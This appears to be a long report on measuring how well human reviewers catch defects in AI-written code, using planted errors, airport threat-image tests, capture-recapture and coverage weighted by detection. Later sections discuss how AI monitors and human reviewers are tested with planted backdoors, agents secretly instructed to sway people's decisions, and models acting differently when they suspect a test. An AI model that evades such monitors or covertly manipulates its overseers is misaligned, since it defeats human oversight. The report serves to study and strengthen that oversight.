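When Parnas and Weiss designed their questionnaires, a good answer was strong evidence that the reviewer had studied the document. A language model can now read the refund change and write a plausible answer in seconds. Daniel could paste it into the form, and his review would look better documented but be no more careful than before. A written answer is also weaker evidence when the same model wrote both the answer and the code, since it may repeat a mistake it made in the code.

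Questioning reviewers aloud makes it harder for them to rely on memorised answers, because they are less likely to have one ready for an unexpected follow-up question. In the other fictional case from Bodkin and colleagues, a team explains its overall design well and fails only when an auditor asks for more detail. Short notice also leaves less time to cram. Bodkin and colleagues propose these precautions, which are reasonable, but have not tested them. Oral questions can also penalise people who are anxious or working in a second language, so under the proposal auditors must allow for both and check that they have understood each answer.

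A small team could use a version that takes less effort. After Ruth approves the refund change, a colleague could pick one function and ask her what would happen if it ran twice. The colleague might be able to tell within five minutes whether she had read it, but not whether she would have caught every fault in it.

### Questions that become routine

People can also learn to complete a demanding form without thinking. If reviewers have to answer the question about conditions and payments for every change, they may start copying earlier answers. Long questionnaires make this more likely. Laitenberger and colleagues warn that checklists often have too many questions, give little guidance on how to answer them, and focus on kinds of defects that have been found before.

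Interest can fade even within a day. In a trial Clements describes, 12 reviewers worked together to write code that used a new design. They generally liked the exercise, but the first problem took about three hours, and by the afternoon they had "a glazed look" in their eyes. The NASA and Bosch experiments lasted only days, so they can't show whether structured reading still helps after six months of daily use.

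An organisation could vary the questions and tie each one to a particular part of the change. It could also choose some answers at random and ask the reviewer to defend them. The evidence for this second measure is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and relied on it less. This supports the idea that people check more carefully when they may have to explain themselves, but it doesn't show how often an organisation would need to ask reviewers to defend their answers.

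### Fewer items reviewed

Active review usually takes longer, so a team with fixed hours will review fewer items. In the first Bosch run, perspective readers took 26% more time than checklist readers. At that rate, a team that could review 100 programs with a checklist could review about 79 with perspective reading. Checklist teams found at least 58% of defects on average, so a gain of 13 percentage points improved detection by at most about 22%. The team would find about as many defects in 79 programs with perspective reading as in 100 with a checklist, or slightly fewer.

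Laitenberger and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, because the average effort per defect was lower for perspective teams in all three runs. But they calculated the effort per defect for each team before averaging, which gives extra weight to teams that found very few defects. Only the second run showed a clear difference in reading effort per defect. In the third run, perspective readers found more defects in less time, so the objection doesn't apply to that run.

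These results suggest that structured reading can lower nominal coverage with little or no loss of effective coverage. A manager who sees only the nominal figure would think review had got worse. The case for active review is stronger for changes where a missed defect would do serious harm, since the team can focus its extra time on those.

Random selection is the main way to limit the cost of comprehension audits. If a share f of a company's work would fail an audit, and the auditors pick n pieces at random, the chance of at least one failure is:

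1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, nine audits give at least a 90% chance of finding a failure. If a tenth would fail, the company needs 22 audits for the same chance, and if one piece in a hundred would, about 230. At 52 hours each, 230 audits would take nearly 12,000 hours. A small random sample can therefore reveal that a company has lost track of much of what its AI systems produce, but it will probably miss a single dangerous change that nobody understood. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also select work that looks risky, for example because people spent little time on it.

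If auditors question reviewers about a 5% sample of changes, detection in the other 95% will improve only if the chance of being questioned makes reviewers read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to happen, and their proposed trial would ask staff whether the audits had changed how they work. Staff answers would be weak evidence on their own, since reviewers may be poor judges of how they read. A better test would be to plant errors in changes the auditors had not selected and see whether the audits led reviewers to catch more of them.

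## Estimating detection with planted errors and other tests

To measure how often reviewers catch defects, an organisation has to know which items contained defects, including any that everybody missed. The most direct solution is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Planting errors in code

Suppose the online shop wants to test its code reviewers. An organiser chooses the kinds of defect that would do the most harm, such as a missing permission check or a refund that can be issued twice. The organiser adds each defect to an ordinary change without telling the reviewer. Some comparable changes should have no planted defect, because a reviewer who objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Ghanem recommends including such controls.

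When the reviewer reaches a decision, the organiser records whether they identified the planted defect. A complaint about a nearby variable name doesn't count. The organiser then removes the defect, whether or not the reviewer caught it, and explains the test. The original change still needs a proper review, because someone who finds a planted defect may stop looking for others.

Reviewers may find real defects that nobody planted. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems searched open-source software for 63 planted security flaws. According to Ghanem, they found 54 (86%), along with 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. Scoring every report outside the planted list as a false alarm would have counted those 18 as mistakes.

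### Threat images at airports

Airports have long tested security staff in a similar way. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added one. If the screener doesn't respond in time, a message reports the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). After catching a projected threat, the screener has to examine the bag again with the added image removed.

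In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. To check whether screeners' scores on these images reflected real ability, the researchers compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags.

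Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, with a one-standard-deviation increase in projection score raising the odds of passing by nearly 50%. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who catches 90% of projected threats should not be expected to catch 90% of real ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners with each other or over time than for estimating the real detection rate.

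Detection also depended heavily on the difficulty of the test. The researchers' model implies that a screener with an average projection score, looking for a gun at one of the airport's checkpoints, had an 82% chance of catching the easiest covert items, 61% for the middle group and 35% for the hardest. Staff reassessed the items' difficulty after they knew the result, so they may have rated missed items as harder. Even so, an organisation could get a high or low detection rate by planting easy or difficult items.

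### How many plants an estimate needs

If reviewers catch 9 of 30 planted defects, their estimated detection probability is 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15–0.49. At the same catch rate, the interval would be 0.21–0.40 with 100 planted defects and 0.25–0.36 with 300. These intervals are valid only if the results are independent. If the same three people review all 30 changes, the uncertainty about the whole team is larger.

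A combined figure can also hide large differences between kinds of defect. Suppose reviewers catch 8 of 15 wrong currency symbols and 1 of 15 double payments. The total is still 9 of 30, but the catch rate is 53% for currency symbols and 7% for double payments. If most of the team's real defects resemble the double payments, 0.30 is far too high an estimate of the share its reviewers catch.

Estimating detection separately for each kind of defect and range of review time requires many more planted errors. Five kinds of defect and three ranges of review time make 15 combinations, so 30 planted errors would provide two for each. If reviewers missed both errors in a combination, the confidence interval for its detection rate would run from zero to 0.84. Planting 100 errors for each combination would require 1,500 in total. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, that would take about 52,000 reviews,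 or more than four years for a team that reviews 1,000 changes a month.

A team could reduce this number by testing only its most harmful kinds of defect. It could also fit a detection curve to all the results instead of estimating each time range separately, but the estimates would then depend partly on whether the curve had the right shape. Because writing up a defect takes time, the team should record the time before the first comment on the planted defect as well as the total.

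Judging individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability on a scale from 0, where differences in scores are entirely due to chance, to 1, where they are entirely due to real differences between people. When the average catch rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of about 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. For scores that can lead to compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Over the four years, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 481. Few code reviewers would see that many planted errors, so a software team should use the results to judge its review process rather than its staff.

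### Unrealistic plants and recognised tests

A plant gives a misleading result if reviewers can recognise it as a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats. The screeners judged 34% to have a visible flaw, such as an object passing through the heel of a shoe, or to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the machine had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the threat to a bag. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons, which would raise their scores even if they became worse at finding real threats.

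A programmer who adds a fault by hand to AI-written code may also leave clues, such as a different naming style. The shop could avoid this by reusing faults that its AI tools had made. It should change them regularly, because people remember old ones. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year. The catch rate rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images.

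People can also recognise when they are being tested. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes covert tests of airport screeners by local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners performed worse than in the local tests. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) gives some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag.

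Differences in how local teams built their test items may also have contributed. But for checked baggage, local and outside testers' results were similar enough to meet the TSA's standard, perhaps because those screeners don't see who brought the bag. The TSA's inspectors now test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because they found no reliable way to stop news of a test from spreading. A software team has a similar problem if all its planted errors come from one account or arrive in the same week.

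### Effects on attention

Planted errors may improve review as well as measure it. The TSA uses projected threats partly to keep screeners attentive, and the projections also make threats less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in the laboratory that adding known targets, with feedback after each response, reliably reduced misses of rare targets. The benefit seemed to come from people expecting targets more often rather than from the feedback. But the known targets appeared to draw attention towards objects that shared their features, so planting wrong currency symbols might not help reviewers notice double payments.

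Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case. A single reader might still do better with test cases than without them. The airport study can't show whether test items improve detection either, because it had no comparison group of screeners who didn't see projected threats.

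If planted errors make reviewers more attentive, the measured detection rate applies only while planting continues. A team that plants errors in 3% of changes for a month and then stops can't assume that its reviewers will remain as careful. Planting fewer errors would disrupt normal work less, but a precise estimate would take longer.

### Keeping plants away from users

Planting a software defect is riskier than projecting an image of a gun onto an airport scanner's screen, because the defect is real code. If the reviewer approves it, the shop's systems may publish it within minutes. Another developer could also copy the faulty lines before the organiser removes them.

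The safest method is to show the reviewer a separate copy of the change, which the shop's systems can't release but which looks and behaves like an ordinary pull request. If the shop plants defects in real pull requests instead, it needs to block merging automatically until the organiser removes the defect and someone else confirms the removal. The organiser should also keep a list of all active planted defects and who is responsible for each. Some changes, such as urgent security repairs, are unsuitable for a test because even a short delay could do harm.

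Tests can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that when a screener suspects a threat and the machine reports that it did not plant one, the screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Similarly, a code reviewer who raises a concern and learns that it was not a planted defect might drop a valid objection.

### Capture-recapture

*Capture-recapture* estimates how many defects exist without planting any. Ecologists use the method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of a second catch have marks. In code review, two people inspect the same work separately and compare their lists:

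N = (n1 × n2) / m

N is the estimated total number of defects, n1 and n2 are the numbers each reviewer found, and m is the number both found.

If one reviewer finds 20 defects and a second finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15, which suggests that the first reviewer catches two-thirds of defects. If 20 defects are two-thirds of the total, the total is 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five remain.

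The formula assumes that the two reviewers miss defects independently, but some defects are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 40 defects, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of 20 hard ones. On average, each finds 20 and they share about 16. The formula then estimates a total of about 24. The reviewers found about that many between them, so they appear to have missed almost nothing when they actually missed about 16.

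The estimate also falls if one reviewer sees the other's comments, because their lists then overlap more. Differences in expertise can raise it. Suppose there are 30 defects, and a payments specialist finds 20 while a page-layout specialist finds 15. If five defects are on both lists, the reviewers have found all 30 between them, but the formula gives 60.

The estimate can also be unstable when the overlap is small. In Porter and colleagues' experiment at Lucent, reviewers typically found no defects in common, and the formula is undefined when m is zero. A small pull request may contain only one defect or none, so a team would have to combine lists from many changes. It would also have to check that the reported defects were real, since mistaken reports that appear on only one list inflate the estimate.

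### Re-reviewing a sample and tracing escapes

An organisation can also choose some approved work at random and re-examine it in much greater depth. A specialist might spend hours on each change and run extra tests, without seeing the original reviewer's comments. Lijo treats a similar blind audit of finished work as the key way to measure errors, and counts as a defect anything the person who requested the work would send back.

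The company in the earlier example produces 1,000 items a month, and its reviewers catch 28 defects. If a re-review of 100 approved items finds two more, the best estimate is that 20 escaped in total, which would mean the reviewers caught 28 of 48, or 58%. But two defects in 100 items are also consistent with anything from about 2 to 70 escapes, or a detection rate anywhere from 92% down to 29%.

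A deep re-review finds defects that the company's AI tools and staff really made, unlike planted errors, but the specialist will miss some of them. If the re-review finds only two-thirds of the defects that remain, the estimate of 20 escapes should be 30. The company can test what share the specialist finds by planting errors in some of the work to be re-reviewed.

Tracing defects that cause trouble later takes less work than planting errors. A developer uses the project's history to find the change that introduced the fault, then looks up its review. The developer may find that nobody opened the faulty file, or that a reviewer raised the problem and approved the change anyway. This helps the team understand why the review failed and gives it realistic defects to plant.

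Tracing is a poor way to calculate a detection rate, because many defects take years to appear or never do. Suppose reviewers catch 28 defects and miss 22, but only five of the missed ones appear within six months. At that point the company would calculate a detection rate of 85% (28 of 33), but the true rate is 56% (28 of 50).

### AI errors unlike any planted

People tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, while AI tools may make different ones. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate for the AI's own flaws by their miss rate for independently planted ones. If reviewers miss 60% of the AI's flaws and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the planted errors overstate how well reviewers catch the AI's flaws. A ratio of 1 would mean reviewers miss both kinds equally often.

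To use this method, a team needs a collection of known AI flaws, which it could build from deep re-reviews and traced escapes. That collection would still leave out flaws that nobody has found. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each kind of flaw, because a reviewer may do well on memory errors and badly on permissions. Ghanem also recommends repeating the measurement whenever the AI model changes. Ghanem reports no new measurements, but expects ratios above 1 when the AI that checks the code comes from the same model family as the AI that wrote it.

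Some failures can't be tested by changing the code. If the shop asked its AI tool for the wrong refund policy, the code could follow the request exactly and still harm customers. To test for that, the organiser would have to plant an error in the request.

### How many clean audits justify skipping review

A team may want to stop reviewing a kind of task that its AI tools almost always get right. Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, so they can't show whether the AI makes few enough mistakes to justify stopping. Lijo's rule is to stop only after roughly 3/q audits in a row find no defect, where q is the highest error rate the team can tolerate.

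As in the earlier calculation for comprehension audits, the chance that k randomly chosen items are all clean is (1 − q)^k if the true error rate is q. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than q, the team needs enough items to reduce this chance to 5%:

k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. The team needs 299 clean audits for a tolerable rate of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. In Lijo's main example, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%, which requires 352 clean audits.

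A good tool can easily fail this test. If the tolerable rate is 1% and the tool's true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 audits without a defect. A team that finds one defect can still reach the same confidence with a larger sample of about 4.7/q items. The team should decide in advance how to handle defects, because if it restarts the count after each one, even a tool with an unacceptable error rate will eventually pass.

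The rule also assumes that the audits catch every defect. If they catch half, the team needs twice as many audits. The result applies only to the kind of task and the AI model that the team audited, so the team would need new evidence after a major change of model. For errors so harmful that the tolerable rate is one in a million, the rule requires about three million clean audits, which is too many for it to be a practical way to justify skipping review.

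### A proposed public measure

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that leading AI companies report the share of planted flaws that both their AI monitors and their human reviewers miss. "Handoff" is their term for companies giving AI agents more and more of the work of developing AI, including reviewing it and making decisions. In controlled tests, each company would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout its agents' work.

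Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite airport screening as a precedent. Another is the requirement that American clinical laboratories analyse samples whose results only the testers know. Outside testers have already planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the authors know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors. They accept that such tests probably overstate detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

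A single miss rate for monitors and people together would be a poor measure of the human reviewers. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws, its monitors catch 950 and people catch 5 of the other 50. The combined miss rate is 4.5%, and it would have been 5% if the people had caught nothing. The estimate for people alone would also be imprecise, since 5 catches out of 50 are consistent with a detection rate from 3% to 22%. Companies should therefore report separate results for monitors and people, and plant enough flaws that get past the monitors to estimate the people's detection rate precisely.

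The proposed measure also seems to count a flaw as caught once a monitor flags it, even if nobody acts on the warning. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and after automated filtering, people review about 50. The authors separately propose measuring how long companies take to review and fix flagged problems. That would help if companies also reported the flags that no person reviews.

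They would also test important decisions by planting flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how often people overrule those proposals. In a trial they cite, 86% of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That figure doesn't show how often the agent changed anyone's mind, because some people would have chosen the same option without the agent. A company running such a test would need a comparison group whose agents had no instruction to favour either option.

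## Calculating review coverage weighted by the chance of detection

Once an organisation has estimated how often its reviews catch defects, it can combine those estimates with its review log to calculate effective coverage and publish it next to nominal coverage.

Number the items from 1 to N. Let r_i be 1 if someone reviewed item i and 0 if nobody did. Let p_i be the estimated chance that the review of item i would have caught a given kind of defect, had the item contained one. If nobody reviewed the item, p_i is zero. Then:

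Nominal coverage = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) / N

Effective coverage = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

Effective coverage can never exceed nominal coverage, and the two are equal only if every review is certain to catch the defect.

### A thousand AI-written changes

Suppose a company's AI tools write 1,000 changes in a month, each 120 lines long. Reviewers approve 600 of them in about ten seconds each, skim 250 for three minutes each, read 100 closely for forty minutes each, and never open the other 50. The detection probabilities below are illustrative.

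| What the reviewer did | Changes | Detection probability | Catches if every change had one defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in seconds | 600 | 0.03 | 18 |
| Skimmed | 250 | 0.30 | 75 |
| Read closely | 100 | 0.70 | 70 |
| Did not review | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All changes | 1,000 | – | 163 |

Nominal coverage is 95% and effective coverage is 16.3%. If 50 of the changes contained a defect, spread evenly across the table, reviewers would catch about eight of them.

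The company could raise nominal coverage to 100% by having reviewers spend eight minutes clicking on the 50 unopened changes, but this would add only 0.15 percentage points to effective coverage. If reviewers instead skimmed 50 of the changes they had approved within seconds, effective coverage would rise by 1.35 percentage points. That would take more than two hours and leave nominal coverage at 95%, so a manager whose targets use the nominal figure has no reason to assign this work.

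### The precedent from search and rescue

Search-and-rescue planners have a similar problem when a team searches a hillside and finds nobody. They need to know how likely the team was to find the missing person if that person was there. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a review of American practice, explains how to calculate this from Koopman's theory.

The calculation starts with the *effective sweep width*, which measures how easy an object is to find in particular conditions. If searchers find everything within 50 feet on either side of their path and nothing beyond, the sweep width is 100 feet. If they find half of the objects within 100 feet on either side, they find the same number per mile, so the sweep width is still 100 feet. Planners multiply this width by the total distance the searchers walk and divide by the area of the ground. They call the result *coverage*,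 and use it to calculate the probability of detection (POD):

POD = 1 − e^(−coverage)

Suppose five people with a sweep width of 100 feet each walk 2,000 feet through an area of two million square feet. Coverage is 0.5 and the POD is 39%. If they walk twice as far, coverage is 1.0 and the POD is 63%. These PODs follow the curve used earlier for reviewing time, with search coverage in place of t/T. According to the review of land searches, a coverage of 1.0 doesn't mean that searchers scanned every piece of ground.

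Sweep widths come from experiments in which observers record every chance to detect an object, including the misses. The U.S. Coast Guard has run such experiments for more than twenty years and publishes tables of sweep widths for different conditions at sea. Some early land-search studies were less useful because they combined results for objects that differed greatly in visibility. Averaging reviewers' results for spelling errors with their results for security flaws would be the same mistake.

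Planning methods that use search theory seem to work well in practice. In one set of US Navy searches, 73% of the 48 planned by computer succeeded, compared with 32% of the 157 planned by hand, even though operators tended to use the computer for harder searches. The program also chose where to search, so these results don't show that its detection estimates were accurate.

Search planners separately estimate the chance that each area contains the missing person. If some changes are riskier than others, a company should similarly estimate each change's chance of containing a defect and weight the change accordingly. Effective coverage equals the share of defects caught only when every change is equally likely to contain one. If the 100 closely read changes were five times as likely as the others to contain a defect, reviewers would catch about 32% of all defects rather than 16%.

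### Reporting a range

The graphs in the *IAMSAR Manual* (2019), an international guide to air and sea rescue, have two detection curves, one for ideal search conditions and one for poor conditions. A company can likewise report a range that reflects the uncertainty in its tests. Suppose it obtained its estimates by planting 30 defects in each reviewed tier:

| Tier | Planted defects caught | 95% interval for detection probability | Contribution to effective coverage, in percentage points |
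|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in seconds | 1 of 30 | 0.001–0.17 | 0.1–10.3 |
| Skimmed | 9 of 30 | 0.15–0.49 | 3.7–12.4 |
| Read closely | 21 of 30 | 0.51–0.85 | 5.1–8.5 |

The three estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. If their errors are independent, the combined range is about 12% to 26%. Quick approvals contribute the most uncertainty because there are so many of them. If the company planted another 100 defects in that tier and reviewers caught them at the same rate, the top of the range would fall to about 22%.

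Sorting the reviews into tiers is harder than it looks in the table, because the company can't know in advance which changes people will skim. If Daniel notices a planted defect at a glance and spends five minutes describing it, his total time puts the review in a slower tier. The measured detection rate is then too low for quick approvals and too high for slower reviews. Sorting by the time before the first comment has the opposite problem, because a careful reviewer may find the defect early and be counted as quick.

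The company can avoid this by planting defects in a random sample of all its changes, including those that nobody will review. The share that reviewers catch is a direct estimate of effective coverage. If they catch 15 of 90, the estimate is 17%, with a range of about 10% to 26%. Tiers are still useful between tests because they let the company update the figure from its log each month without planting more defects.

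### Different figures for different defects

The probabilities in the example could be averages over four equally common kinds of defect:

| Kind of defect | Approved in seconds | Skimmed | Read closely | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong currency symbol | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 29.6% |
| Wrong tax rate | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 21.3% |
| Missing permission check | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 14.3% |
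| Double payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 16.3% |

No reviewer catches double payments, however long they read, but the average doesn't show this. If the company reported only the average, 16.3%, it might give reviewers more time, when it needs a payments specialist or an automated test that sends two requests at once.

The average also depends on which defects the company includes and how it weights them. If it dropped double payments from its tests, effective coverage would rise to 21.7% even if reviewers changed nothing. If four-fifths of its real defects were double payments, reviewers would catch only about 4% of defects. A company should therefore publish a figure for each serious kind of defect and explain how it weighted any average.

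### Simpler reports

A company without detection estimates can still report how closely people review. The table applies several possible measures to the same 1,000 changes. One is Naito's ratio of the reviewing time available to the time needed to review everything at the required depth. The reviewers spent about 81 hours. If that was all the time they had, and the required depth was forty minutes per change, the ratio is 12%.

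| Report | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal coverage | 95% | Counts a glance as a full review |
| Coverage by depth tier | 60% approved in seconds, 25% skimmed, 10% read closely, 5% unreviewed | Gives no estimate of what each tier catches |
| Share reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower | 10% | Treats a three-minute review like a ten-second one |
| Distribution of review times | 63% of reviews took ten seconds, 26% three minutes and 11% forty minutes | Hard to compare when changes differ in size |
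| Naito's ratio | 12% | Measures available time, even if reviewers spend it on something else |
| Effective coverage | 16.3%, with a range of 12–26% | Depends on detection estimates |

A single average review time would be misleading. The mean is about five minutes per reviewed change, but the median is ten seconds, and no review in the example took five minutes.

Reporting coverage by depth tier is probably the best starting point, because it doesn't require detection estimates and readers can apply their own. Giving partial reviews less weight has a precedent in American cytology laboratories, which already count some partly examined slides as half a slide. The company has to publish the rules for its tiers, because otherwise readers can't tell what "skimmed" means.

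### What the log would need

GitHub's sample approval record contains some of the information needed for these reports:

| Information about each change | In the sample approval record? |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's account | Yes |
| Exact version of the code | Yes, as a commit identifier |
| Decision, time of submission and any comment | Yes |
| Start time and active reading time | No |
| Files displayed, and for how long | No |
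| Size, excluding files that a tool generated | No, but a program can calculate it from the diff |
| Kind of change and level of risk | No |
| AI model that wrote it, and who gave the instructions | No |
| Whether the reviewer saw an AI review first | No |
| Defects found later, with their dates and severity | No |

Some of the missing information is practical to collect. Cisco's review tool recorded the hours people spent as early as 2006, and scroll logs can show which files a reviewer never displayed. Recording which code came from AI is harder, because people and AI tools often write parts of the same change. Chan and colleagues point to a labelling standard for AI-generated code that Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, proposed in 2026.

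The company should also record AI reviews separately from human ones, so that it can calculate effective coverage for each.

### Two proposals from 2026

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their own research. One covers a random sample of AI-generated work, including pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how the company monitored model training. For each item, the company would record what kind of human review it received and how much AI helped with that review. It would also describe any defects, their severity, and whether people found them during review, after review but before release, or after release.

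Interpreting these data requires knowing when each defect was found. Suppose 5% of changes contain a defect and half of the defects that escape review are found later. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the company would eventually know of about 4.3 defects per 100 closely read changes but only 2.6 per 100 changes approved in seconds, so careful review would appear to produce worse code. If the company counts only the defects found after review, closely read changes correctly look better, with about 0.8 defects per 100 compared with 2.4 per 100 for quick approvals.

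Chan and colleagues also propose software that tracks how researchers divide their time, including how much of it they spend reviewing AI output. They warn that the software can't measure mental effort or thinking away from the computer, and that it raises privacy concerns. They expect the record of defects to take more work than any of the other oversight measures they recommend to companies.

In July 2026, Ghanem proposed indicators of whether human review is effective:

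| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted faults that reviewers catch without AI help |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue |
| Information | Fields missing from the records of decisions |
| Independent judgement | Share of decisions where the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the AI's, and how often they disagreed |
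| Attention | Catch rate for planted faults over time, and how often reviewers overrule the AI compared with its known error rate |
| Independence from the developers | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in practice drills |

These indicators include things that effective coverage leaves out, such as whether a reviewer can stop the system after spotting a problem. According to Ghanem, a reviewer without the necessary competence, information and time "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". If only the 100 close readings in the example met those conditions, the company would report 10% coverage.

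Ghanem also proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that when there is too much work, auditing a sample will catch more faults than asking people to approve everything. In the example, reviewers could read 121 changes closely in 81 hours, giving effective coverage of 8.5%, about half of what they achieved by spreading their time. If the quick approvals and skimmed reviews had caught nothing, the original approach would have given only 7%, and sampling would have been slightly better. Which approach is better therefore depends on how much people catch when they hurry. This comparison also leaves out what a company could learn from a careful audit, such as how to stop its AI tool from repeating a fault.

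### What AI companies publish

Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's published figures that people received between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal AI agents' coding sessions for review. Anthropic reported that its reviews of internal agents' work almost always take place within a week of the activity. In one incident at OpenAI, an AI monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

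These figures show the amount and speed of review, but not how long people spent on each session or what share of problems they noticed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work. In Anthropic's earlier test, people caught 13.6% of disguised dangerous commands, but that detection rate applies to permission requests rather than reviews of finished work.

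A simple average over all agent activity would also be hard to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's main internal platform produces 50 to 100 million records of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. Even if those reviews were perfect, effective coverage by people would be at most 0.0001%. But AI monitors select records that seem suspicious for people to review. If those 50 records included half of all serious problems, perfect reviewers would catch half of all serious problems. For this kind of review, a company would need to weight records by risk and test how often its monitors miss a problem.

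### False precision

A figure such as 16.3% can look far more exact than the evidence justifies. The company should round it, publish the range and show the detection probabilities it used, so that readers can substitute their own. If it has no detection estimates, it should report depth tiers instead of effective coverage.

The nominal figure has the same problem, because treating 95% coverage as 95% protection assumes that every review catches every defect. A range of 12% to 26% is wide, but it rules out that assumption.

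Comparisons between companies are less reliable because, as in the airport tests, the result depends heavily on how hard the planted items are to detect. Two companies' figures would be comparable only if both companies planted similar defects in similar work.

### Reviewers who leave windows open

If managers set targets for review time, reviewers can meet them by leaving changes open without reading them. Suppose Daniel and his colleagues keep all 600 of their quick approvals open for three minutes. The log now shows 850 skimmed changes, and the old estimates give an effective coverage of 32.5%, about twice the true figure.

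New tests with planted defects would correct this. Reviewers would still catch only 93 of every 850 defects in that tier, so the tier's measured detection probability would fall from 0.30 to 0.11 and effective coverage would return to 16.3%. The company therefore has to repeat its tests after it starts using review time as a target. Measuring active time, such as time spent scrolling, makes cheating less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

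Naito expects people to optimise against any published measure and recommends occasional audits with planted errors to detect declining performance. Ghanem recommends keeping the planted errors confidential so that reviewers can't prepare for them.

A team can also raise its average by splitting up easy work. If it added 100 separate spelling corrections, each with a 0.95 chance of someone catching a mistake, effective coverage would rise from 16.3% to 23.5%, even though nobody had read the other changes more closely. Weighting each change by its risk would remove most of this increase.

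### Skilled reviewers who read quickly

Depth tiers can be unfair to experts, because a fast reader can also be the best one, as in the Norwegian mammography trial. A programmer who has maintained the refund page for years might understand in three minutes a change that would take Ruth forty.

The team's effective coverage can still be right. Suppose experts did 50 of the 250 skimmed reviews and had a 0.70 chance of catching a defect, while reviewers in the other 200 had a 0.20 chance. The average is still 0.30, as in the original table. It would be wrong only for an individual reviewer, or if experts' share of the reviews later changed.

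Managers should therefore not use the tiers to judge individuals. Few software teams could plant enough defects to test each person reliably. A team could more easily make separate estimates for two groups, such as people who maintain the code and people who are new to it.

### Estimates that go out of date

Detection estimates can quickly become outdated when the AI changes. Suppose a new model stops making obvious mistakes and makes mostly subtle ones. The detection probabilities fall to 0.01 for quick approvals, 0.10 for skimmed changes and 0.50 for close readings. Effective coverage is now 8.1%, but a company using its old estimates would still report 16.3%.

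The code may still be safer. If the new model reduced the number of defects from 50 to 20 per 1,000 changes, about 18 would escape review, compared with 42 before, even though effective coverage had halved. The company should report its estimated defect rate alongside effective coverage, so that readers don't assume that lower coverage means more defects are escaping.

Repeating the tests after every model change, as Ghanem recommends, could be expensive for a company that changes models every few months. Search-and-rescue planners have the same difficulty. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Evaluating Search Effectiveness* calls the traditional method of measuring detection "exceptionally resource intensive" and notes that there is no adequate method for evaluating AI systems that look for people or objects.

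A company could reduce the cost by planting a few defects every month and running a larger test after a major model change. It should publish each figure with the date of the test and the name of the model that wrote the code. Until the company has tested reviewers on the new model's mistakes, it should widen the range or report only depth tiers, which it can still calculate from the log.
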